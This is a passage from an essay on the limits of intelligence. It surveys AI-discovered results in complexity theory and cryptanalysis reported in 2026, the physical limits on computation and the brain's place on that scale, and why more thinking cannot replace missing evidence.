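| 9/4 | October 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 7.7 times |

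No one, however intelligent, will ever add a row with a lower exponent. The theorem covers every method that works by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the numbers in the grids, but not methods that manipulate their digits in some other way.

In practice, however, the constant factors matter. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' joking term for methods that are faster only on inputs too large to exist. Each step down in the table is progress toward the limit, but the latest one would not help even a company that multiplies matrices all day.

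### The Fourier transform

On the same day in November, OpenAI settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, which converts a recording into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The obvious method compares every sample with every frequency and takes about n² steps for n samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. For a million samples, it takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software all use the fast Fourier transform.

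In October, OpenAI had already found a method that barely beat n log n. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson gives its running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million samples, even without any constant factor, this would save less than one step out of 20 million.

The November result is far stronger. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that about n√(log n) steps are both sufficient and necessary, apart from arbitrarily small powers of log n. The new method processes many signals together and uses a polynomial to predict most of the results. The prediction fails at a few positions that are known in advance, and the method corrects those separately.

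The matching lower bound applies to any method in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Earlier proofs needed extra restrictions. In 1973, for example, Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n steps are necessary if no weight is larger than 1. Without such restrictions, nobody had shown that any specific calculation of this kind takes more than a fixed multiple of n steps.

For a million samples, √(log n) is about 4.5, so even a perfect version of the new method would be only four or five times faster than the one from 1965. For computing these weighted sums, a computer 100 times faster would therefore help someone who already uses the fast Fourier transform more than any better algorithm could. The theorem doesn't cover the time real programs spend moving data around, where a clever engineer may still find savings.

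### Hypotheses that turned out to be false

When researchers can't prove a lower bound, they often assume one and work out what would follow. Several of these assumptions had stood for decades before AI systems refuted them in October 2026.

One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches the rest from both ends at once for two others that cancel it. For a list of n numbers, that makes n searches of at most n steps each, or at most n² steps in total. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could have an exponent lower than 2.

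Another was about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of n towns. The standard method checks whether stopping at each town shortens the journey between each pair, which takes about n³ steps. Again, researchers assumed the exponent couldn't be reduced.

Both assumptions were wrong. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An unreleased Anthropic model had found the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. If we ignore constant factors, the new method for 3SUM saves about 1 percent of the work on a list of a million numbers. It would save half the work only on a list whose length is a 377-digit number.

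Multiplying whole numbers was a similar case. The best previous method for two n-bit numbers took about n log n steps, and OpenAI found one that takes slightly fewer. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) judged the new bound plausible but called it "utterly ridiculous", because experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. He pointed out that most of the other results OpenAI released at the time, by contrast, had been expected to be true.

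### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most influential of these assumptions was about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. One condition might be that Ann comes to the party, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists to try.

Some methods are faster than trying every list. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 8 × 10²⁰. Researchers later lowered the base further, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c greater than 1 such that every method takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case.

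OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH in late October 2026, both with machine-checked proofs. Their algorithms run in time 2^(c·n·log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant. This is subexponential, meaning that for every b > 1 it is less than b^n once n is large enough.

The factor shrinks very slowly. Even if the constant were 1, the factor would be 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) variables, 0.13 for 2 to the power 10,000, and 0.02 for 2 to the power one million. It eventually falls below any positive number, which is enough to refute ETH but doesn't help with any problem that a person could write down.

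OpenAI's actual algorithm is exhaustive search on problems with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. Szeider found that another version, in the main text of OpenAI's paper, is exhaustive search on problems with fewer than 2^10,000,000,000 variables.

Anthropic's algorithm is also unusable, because it would overtake the best older methods only on problems that are far too large. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, for counting the solutions to a problem with as many conditions as variables, this crossover point was about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. With help from Claude, Majdoddin lowered it to 2⁴²⁰ before the end of October, but that is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

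Majdoddin also proved that no choice of parts would let an algorithm built on the same plan gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2 to the power 6,000 variables, so a usable algorithm would need a different idea. Nobody has proved that there isn't one, so a more capable mind might find it, but the refutation of ETH gives it little to start from.

Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds of lower bounds for other problems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of this work survives with slightly smaller bounds, although a headline in *WIRED* suggested that decades of it had become irrelevant. The paper replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It implies that no method can solve 3-SAT in only 2^(n^0.99) steps, even if 0.99 is replaced by any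 other fixed number below 1. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting this hypothesis.

For example, ETH implied that finding the shortest round trip through n points on a flat map takes roughly 2^(√n) steps in the worst case. The weaker assumption still rules out an algorithm that takes only 2^(n^0.49) steps. For 10,000 points, ignoring constant factors, the exponent falls from 100 to 91, so the problem remains infeasible for any method that guarantees the exact answer. But the weaker assumption is also unproved, and the experience with ETH is a good reason to be less sure of it.

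### Limits that AI confirmed

AI systems have also proved that some suspected limits are real. One of these limits follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose a host wants to give each guest a colored hat and has a list of rules, each about two guests. One rule might be that if Ann wears red, Bob must wear blue, and if she wears green, he must wear yellow. Each rule covers every color, so one guest's hat determines the other's.

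The host can easily find out whether all the rules can be obeyed by trying each color for one guest, following the rules to everyone they connect to, and checking for a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard when a few rules have to be broken. Under his conjecture, if there are enough colors, it is NP-hard even to tell a list where the host can obey 99 percent of the rules from one where the host can obey at most 1 percent.

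OpenAI's proof of the conjecture in October implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can beat the 87.8 percent guarantee for separating rivals in a class. The upper and lower bounds therefore match at 87.8 percent, but they apply to the quality of an answer instead of the number of steps. Unlike ETH, the conjecture had divided experts. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it for much of her career and never doubted it, although many of her colleagues did.

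The other major confirmation was VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two calculations that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both calculations take every possible way of picking one number from each row and each column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

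The permanent can count the ways to fill 20 jobs with 20 workers. The grid has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 everywhere else. The permanent adds up 2.4 billion billion products, one for each way of matching workers to jobs, and a product is 1 only if every worker can do the job they are matched to. The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n grid in about n³ steps or fewer. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps.

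In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. VP is the class of calculations that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can carry out, and VNP is a seemingly larger class that includes the permanent. (In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.) Anthropic published a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI followed less than four hours later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

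Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent is roughly n to the power of the cube root of ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we ignore constants, the exponent is 1.9 for a grid with 1,000 rows and 2.4 for one with a million. It reaches 10 only when the number of rows has 435 digits. Because the exponent grows without limit, no polynomial method can exist, as Valiant conjectured. OpenAI's bound is a little weaker. Both bounds are so far below 2ⁿ that the amount of computation the permanent requires is still unknown, and a more capable mind might find a much faster method than today's.

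### How the new results affect P versus NP

Aaronson used to be 97 percent confident that P ≠ NP. He lowered this to 95 percent when the two companies refuted ETH, then raised it to 96 percent after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

It is reasonable that these changes are small. The refutation of ETH showed that experts had overestimated the difficulty of an NP-hard problem, but the new algorithms are still far from polynomial time. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is evidence against fast algorithms for NP problems, because a fast way to compute the permanent would have made them much more likely. But most experts already expected VP ≠ VNP, so the proof shouldn't change their minds much.

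Aaronson's expectations of a proof changed more. His first impression was that both proofs compress a calculation and then finish with diagonalization, the trick behind Turing's contrary program. Diagonalization isn't subject to one of the known barriers to proving P ≠ NP. The lower bound for matrix multiplication came a day later. Aaronson had never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself, which helps explain why he now thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off.

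Proofs about ordinary computers, which work with bits and can do more than add and multiply, are still far from establishing that P ≠ NP. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes a new lower bound for circuits made of simple logic gates. It shows that for one specific function, the number of gates needed must grow faster than any fixed multiple of the input size. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require showing that the number of gates needed for some problem in NP grows faster than every polynomial, which the paper notes its bound doesn't do.

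### Cryptography without lower bounds

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely over the internet, relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. A proof that such a system is secure against every fast attack would also prove that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust these systems because many skilled people have looked for better attacks and failed. Those failures are good evidence that other people would fail too, but weaker evidence that a mind with better ideas would.

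In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that was under review as a future American standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. For one full-size version of HAWK, the attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸.

That is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, while a computer 100 times faster would have sped up the attack only 100-fold. Even so, the attack would take about ten trillion years at a trillion operations per second. HAWK wasn't in general use, and its designers later withdrew it from the competition. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models also found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a widely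 used cipher, and that the findings compromised no working systems.

Anthropic published its theoretical attack on two of the new quantum-resistant standards on November 30. Otto reports that, against the versions in use, the attack is far slower than those researchers already knew, and that the number of quantum operations it needs has at least 302 digits. A panel of 21 cryptographers who reviewed the work expects improvements but left open whether they will ever make the attack practical. Three other papers Anthropic released at the same time increased confidence in a slower alternative.

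There were also rumors of larger, unpublished discoveries. On November 25 Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. He was much less sure what the discoveries were and declined to share details. Three days later, Basu and Sabin pointed out that no one had publicly shown that an AI system could break widely used modern encryption. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, listed as rumor a *Washington Post* report that the US National Security Agency had warned technology companies about an unpublished AI discovery.

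On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that there were unpublished findings about cryptography in use today, but they did not confirm every rumor about which systems are vulnerable or how soon anyone could break them.

Organizations can prepare without knowing the details. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the quantum-resistant standards. No one has proved that those standards are secure either, so the US standards agency has also chosen a backup based on different mathematics. This makes it less likely that a single new idea would break both.

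## Physical limits on computation, and how far the brain is from them

Even the best possible algorithm has to run on a physical device, which uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat. Physicists have worked out limits on how fast such a device can run, how much it can store and how little energy it can use. If current physics is right, these limits apply to every mind in the universe.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

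In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why this produces heat in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. At the level of atoms, the laws of physics never turn two different situations into the same one, so the old value can't vanish. If no other part of the computer holds it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

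Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AA battery holds roughly 10,000 joules, enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁴ bits at this minimum.

Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) say in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives the energy of a single electronic switch as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is a few thousand times the minimum. Much of the difference between computers and single switches probably comes from the many switches that each operation needs and from moving data around.

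### Counting through every key

A 256-bit encryption key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A computer that only counted through them, without testing any, would have to change at least one bit for each key. If every change uses Landauer's minimum energy at room temperature, the count takes 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over a life of ten billion years, so the count would use the lifetime output of 2.7 trillion Suns.

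A colder computer would need less energy. In *The Doghouse*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2009) repeats a version of this calculation from his 1996 textbook, in which the computer runs at 3.2 degrees above absolute zero, his figure for the temperature of space. Each erasure then takes 94 times less energy, but the count still takes 29 billion Suns. Making the key just six or seven bits longer would cancel the saving from cooling. Cooling the computer below the temperature of space would require a heat pump, which would use extra energy.

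For a 128-bit key, the same count at room temperature takes about 10¹⁸ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in 31 years. Landauer's minimum therefore doesn't rule out a search of that size, but the search would take far too long on any existing machine.

The cryptographer Ian Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, argued that Schneier was wrong because a computer doesn't have to erase bits. The operation AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, so a computer that keeps only the output loses information. A reversible computer keeps the inputs too. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. The machine can copy out its answer and then run backwards, which clears its working memory without erasing any bits.

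Counting is reversible because every number has exactly one predecessor, so in principle there is no minimum energy for counting through 2²⁵⁶ keys. But all computers make errors, and correcting an error requires erasing the faulty information, which takes energy. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but these circuits save energy mainly when they run slowly.

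A mind could also get more erasures from a finite store of energy by waiting for the universe to cool, but the total is probably still limited. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how a civilisation could think forever on such a store. If it spends half of its remaining energy in each period, and the temperature also halves from one period to the next, each period allows as many erasures as the last, so the total has no limit. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which probably means that the temperature can't fall below a certain point. If so, the energy would eventually run out after a finite number of erasures.

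### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if the computer wastes none of it. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system takes at least h/4E to change into a distinctly different state, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. In a long series of different states, the minimum time per step is about twice as long. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a meter, therefore supports at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. The computer must contain this energy but doesn't use it up.

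The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined quantum theory with Einstein's E = Mc² to get a maximum rate of Mc²/h, or about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of computer. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* notes that his reasoning drew heavy criticism, though other arguments later supported a limit of this general form.

Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, recounts Bremermann's own example of a computer with the mass of the Earth. It could process 10⁷⁵ bits per second, which is tiny compared with the number of black-and-white patterns on a 100 by 100 grid. If the computer had run since the Big Bang and listed one pattern per bit, it could have listed every pattern on a 17 by 17 grid, but even a hundred such computers couldn't have listed every pattern on an 18 by 18 grid.

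At the same rate, an Earth-sized reversible computer could count through all 2²⁵⁶ keys in about two minutes. Schneier concluded that such searches will be infeasible until computers are "built from something other than matter". This overstates the physical limit, but it is sound advice for choosing a key, because nobody is going to convert a planet into energy for computing.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the limit on memory. According to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. If the brain stored five bits at each of 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, a generous figure chosen for illustration, it would hold 5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

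Lloyd applied limits of this kind to a one-kilogram, one-liter computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He found that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To reach that speed, it would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum a thousandfold for computers that perform many operations at once, and a billionfold for those that perform them one at a time.

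Lloyd estimates that a less extreme machine, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible.

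### Light and the size of a mind

No signal can travel faster than light, so a mind can't be both very large and very fast unless its parts work separately for long periods. The quickest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 meters per second and take about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross a brain. Light covers 450 kilometers in that time. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore be 450 kilometers wide and have no more internal delay than a brain does. If it thinks faster, it has to be smaller to keep the same delay relative to its thoughts:

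| Speed of thought | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| Human | 450 km |
| 100 times human | 4.5 km |
| 10,000 times human | 45 m |
| 1,000,000 times human | 45 cm |

A mind 100 times faster than a human could be the size of a small town and still be as closely connected as a brain. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) mentions a much larger computer, the "Dyson brain", which is built around a star. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would take 17 minutes to cross it, which would seem like 28 hours to a part that thought at 100 times human speed. Such a mind would be more like a scattered community of researchers who write to each other than like a single brain, and like that community it would lose some of its effort to duplicated work.

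Lloyd's laptop has this problem even though it is only ten centimeters across, because each of its bits can change billions of times before light crosses the machine. Shrinking the computer would help until it collapsed into a black hole. Gorelik uses this limit to correct Bremermann, who had ignored the size of the machine. A heavier computer has more energy and can take faster steps, but it must also be larger to avoid collapsing, so signals take longer to cross it. The two effects balance at about 10⁴³ steps per second, which on this argument is the most that any computer can take one after another, whatever its mass. Many computers working in parallel can take more in total.

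### The brain's place on the scale

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, comparable to a dim light bulb. The amount of computing the brain does with that power is much less certain. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the number of connections between neurons (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the average number of signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of one signal (1 to 100). The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

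Other estimates are mostly in the same range. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* uses 10¹⁶, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) cites Bostrom's figure of at most 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, but he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at nearly one in ten. The estimates differ so widely because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking.

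Landauer's limit helps at the top of the range. At room temperature, 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, so unless the brain computes reversibly, it can't erase more bits than that. An ordinary arithmetic operation on 32-bit numbers erases up to about 160 bits, by the estimate in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. The table uses that figure and compares several computers with a brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second:

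| Computer | Operations per second | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 100 such brains | 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| 20 watts at Landauer's minimum | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 400 |
| One gigawatt at Landauer's minimum | 2 × 10²⁷ | 20 billion |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²³ |
| Lloyd's laptop | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³³ |

On this high estimate the brain is remarkably efficient, since an ordinary computer using the same 20 watts could do at most about 400 times as much. If the true figure is 10¹⁵, the computer could do at most about 40,000 times as much. But a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. Starting from the high estimate for the brain, computing power could increase 100-fold eleven times before reaching the maximum for a kilogram of ordinary matter, and sixteen times before reaching Lloyd's limit.

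The brain is also much slower than physics allows. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while transistors can switch billions of times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, assumes that reproducing one neural signal takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. A transistor that switches a billion times per second could then reproduce a million signals per second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron that fires 100 times per second. By this estimate, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

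The calculation leaves out the time needed to fetch data from memory, which slows real computers considerably. But the advantage would still be a factor of 100 if each neural signal took 100,000 operations in a row.

### Why operations are not intelligence

Physicists count every change of state as an operation, even when it does nothing useful and involves no thought. Lloyd calculates that two atomic nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, he estimates that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

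Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, asks what a learner could do with all 10¹²⁰ operations. If it had no prior knowledge and had to find the rule behind some data by trying every possible program, it would be guaranteed to succeed only for rules of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. Programmers routinely write programs thousands of times longer because they build on ideas they already have, and Özkural stresses learning step by step for the same reason.

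Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI. They argue that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic task, including chess. Progress comes from searching better, for example by learning to recognize a promising position without playing it out. They estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold per year. At that rate it grows 100-fold every two years, but nobody would conclude that AI systems become 100 times more intelligent in that time.

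The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, illustrates the difference with an example adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has run the experiment. He argues that people have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that a dog with thousands of years to train might learn to play decently. He also points out that Intel's 286 processor from the 1980s was too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran fast enough.

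The comparison with the processor is weak because someone has to give the processor a speech program first, and a faster dog would still have only the program its brain already has. Walsh's example does show that speed alone can't be relied on to produce new abilities. It is a weaker argument against the hundredfold mind, because that mind starts with the abilities of a good researcher, and researchers do make discoveries when they have more time.

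### Are people close to a ceiling?

Walsh also considers limits lower than those of physics. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would predict from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number. An observed link between the size of a primate's brain and the size of its social group suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think people are close to it, but also little reason to think it is far above us.

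In 2016 he nevertheless expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he doubted there would be runaway growth, partly because of diminishing returns. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve forever without ever becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

Yampolskiy answers that diminishing returns don't always imply a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number, even though its terms keep shrinking. But it takes about 10⁴³ terms to reach 100, so if each term took a year's work, the sum would never get there in practice. The two series show that whether shrinking improvements lead to a ceiling depends on how quickly they shrink, and nobody has measured that for minds in general.

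Yampolskiy replies that physical limits exist but may be too far away to affect anything we would notice. The numbers support his view for computing. They don't rule out the lower limit Walsh suggests, which would come from the way intelligence works, since extra operations might not help a mind that had reached it. But Walsh's only evidence for such a limit is the comparison with social groups, and Dunbar's number is itself partly a limit on brains of a given size. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together.

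Evolution also gives us reason to doubt that human intelligence is near a ceiling, since the first species to build a civilisation was probably close to the minimum intelligence needed. However, our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only in the last 12,000 years or so. People then took it up independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that they had long been intelligent enough but lacked something else, such as a milder climate. We may therefore be well above the minimum. But evolution is slow, and 300,000 years is probably too short for it to have taken us from the minimum to the best that any mind could be.

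The limits of the human body could explain why evolution stopped enlarging our brains. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. These limits explain it just as well as the idea that a larger brain wouldn't have been any more intelligent, which the Neanderthals might suggest, since their brains were about as large as ours. A data center doesn't have the body's limits, and can draw a gigawatt, 50 million times as much power as a brain.

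## What cannot be worked out without more evidence

No amount of computing can show which of two identical sealed boxes has a coin in it. Someone has to shake or open one. Many questions in science, medicine and politics are similar, because nobody yet has the facts that would settle them.

### The error that thinking can't remove

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Someone who knows this and has to call each toss should always call heads, and will be right 70 percent of the time. A more intelligent person with the same information can't do better. The error that remains in the best possible prediction from the available information is called irreducible error, and here it is 30 percent of the calls.

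Other errors are avoidable. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard formula to split the average squared error of a prediction into irreducible error and learning error, which comes from not having found the best prediction.

In the coin example, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Someone who forecasts 0.7 every time has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who thinks the coin is fair and forecasts 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which watching more tosses would remove, leaving the other 0.21.

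Irreducible error can still fall if the predictor gets more information. A coin toss follows the laws of mechanics, and the statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands the same way every time. The 70 percent ceiling applies only to people who can't see or control how the coin leaves the hand.

### 100 times the data or 100 times the thought

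If nobody knows how bent the coin is, the obvious method is to toss it many times and count the heads. The share of heads is typically about 4.6 percentage points away from the true 70 percent after 100 tosses, and 0.46 points away after 10,000. So 100 times the data gives only 10 times the precision, because the error falls with the square root of the number of tosses.

This happens because good and bad luck partly cancel out. In 100 tosses, the number of heads is typically 4.6 away from the expected 70. In 10,000 tosses, it is typically 46 away from the expected 7,000, which is ten times as far in 100 times as many tosses.

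Thinking about the same 100 tosses for 100 times as long does not improve the estimate. In the 1940s the statisticians C. R. Rao and Harald Cramér proved a limit on the precision of any method that is right on average, and counting the heads reaches that limit for coin tosses. A mind 100 times more capable than a human would also be about 4.6 points off, unless it knew something else, such as how similar coins behave.

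Similarly, medical researchers need a trial with 100,000 patients to measure a drug's effect ten times as precisely as a trial with 1,000 did.

### Yudkowsky's case that people waste most of their data

In practice, people may rarely use the best method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued this through a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, and the people of an unusually clever Earth realize they are receiving a binary message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, or 4,194,304 bits, and starts again ten years later.

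Each batch is one frame of a film from a universe with five dimensions of space. People have ten years to study each frame, and by the third frame they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Much later, the senders try to teach them the word "rock". People then start to work out how the senders might have evolved, and eventually trick one of the senders into building machines for humanity. This happens half a billion years after the first attempts at conversation, which is only three days for the senders.

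Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. In a game of twenty questions, for example, 20 yes-or-no answers can't reliably single out one object from more than about a million. But he thinks people are so far from this limit that we can infer little from it about what a greater mind could do. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

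The history of that theory gives him some support. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. People had this evidence for 56 years before Einstein, in 1915, came up with the idea that explained it.

How much a better reasoner would gain depends on how much information people now waste. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined two thinkers who receive the same clue each day. One rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, which is the most the clue allows, and the other rules out only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first would need 30 days to find the right one and the second about 72. Perfect reasoning could reduce the data needed 100-fold only if people now use no more than 1 percent of the information in their data. They may use that little of the information in a webcam picture,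 but they use more of the information in 100 coin tosses.

The people in the story also have far more than a hundredfold advantage. They live through half a billion years in three of the senders' days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster.

### When several theories fit

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist argues that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong or at least misleading. In three frames of ordinary video, an apple falls about two centimeters. Over that distance, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. A commenter on the post adds that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, so anyone who prefers simple explanations would choose it.

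Yudkowsky claimed only that Einstein's theory would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. That is more plausible, but the greater mind would still not know which theory was right. It could think of more theories and rule out any that contradict themselves or the existing data, but to choose among the rest it would need an observation for which they predict different results.

Physicists lack the evidence to choose between theories of quantum gravity. General relativity describes gravity and quantum theory describes the other forces, and physicists want one theory that covers both. String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, while loop quantum gravity treats space itself as a network of tiny loops. Both aim to match general relativity wherever it has been tested. The clearest differences between them would appear at energies about a million billion times higher than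 the largest particle collider can reach.

By one common estimate, string theory alone has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. If they were all equally likely, it would take at least 1,661 bits of evidence to single one out. A photo on a phone contains millions of bits, but they don't help if every version predicts the same photo. Yudkowsky's essay includes the same condition, that a bit carries information only about things it is correlated with.

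A more capable mind might find a cheaper test. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed an experiment to see whether gravity can entangle two very small objects, that is, link them in a way that only quantum theory allows. The experiment would not need a giant collider, but someone would still have to build the equipment, and the result would show only whether gravity follows quantum rules, not which theory is right. So Kelly's point that far smarter physicists would still need new data holds here.

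### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Social scientists have measured how well they can predict people's lives from detailed data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict what happened to children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each from the child's first nine years, including interviews with parents and teachers and test results.

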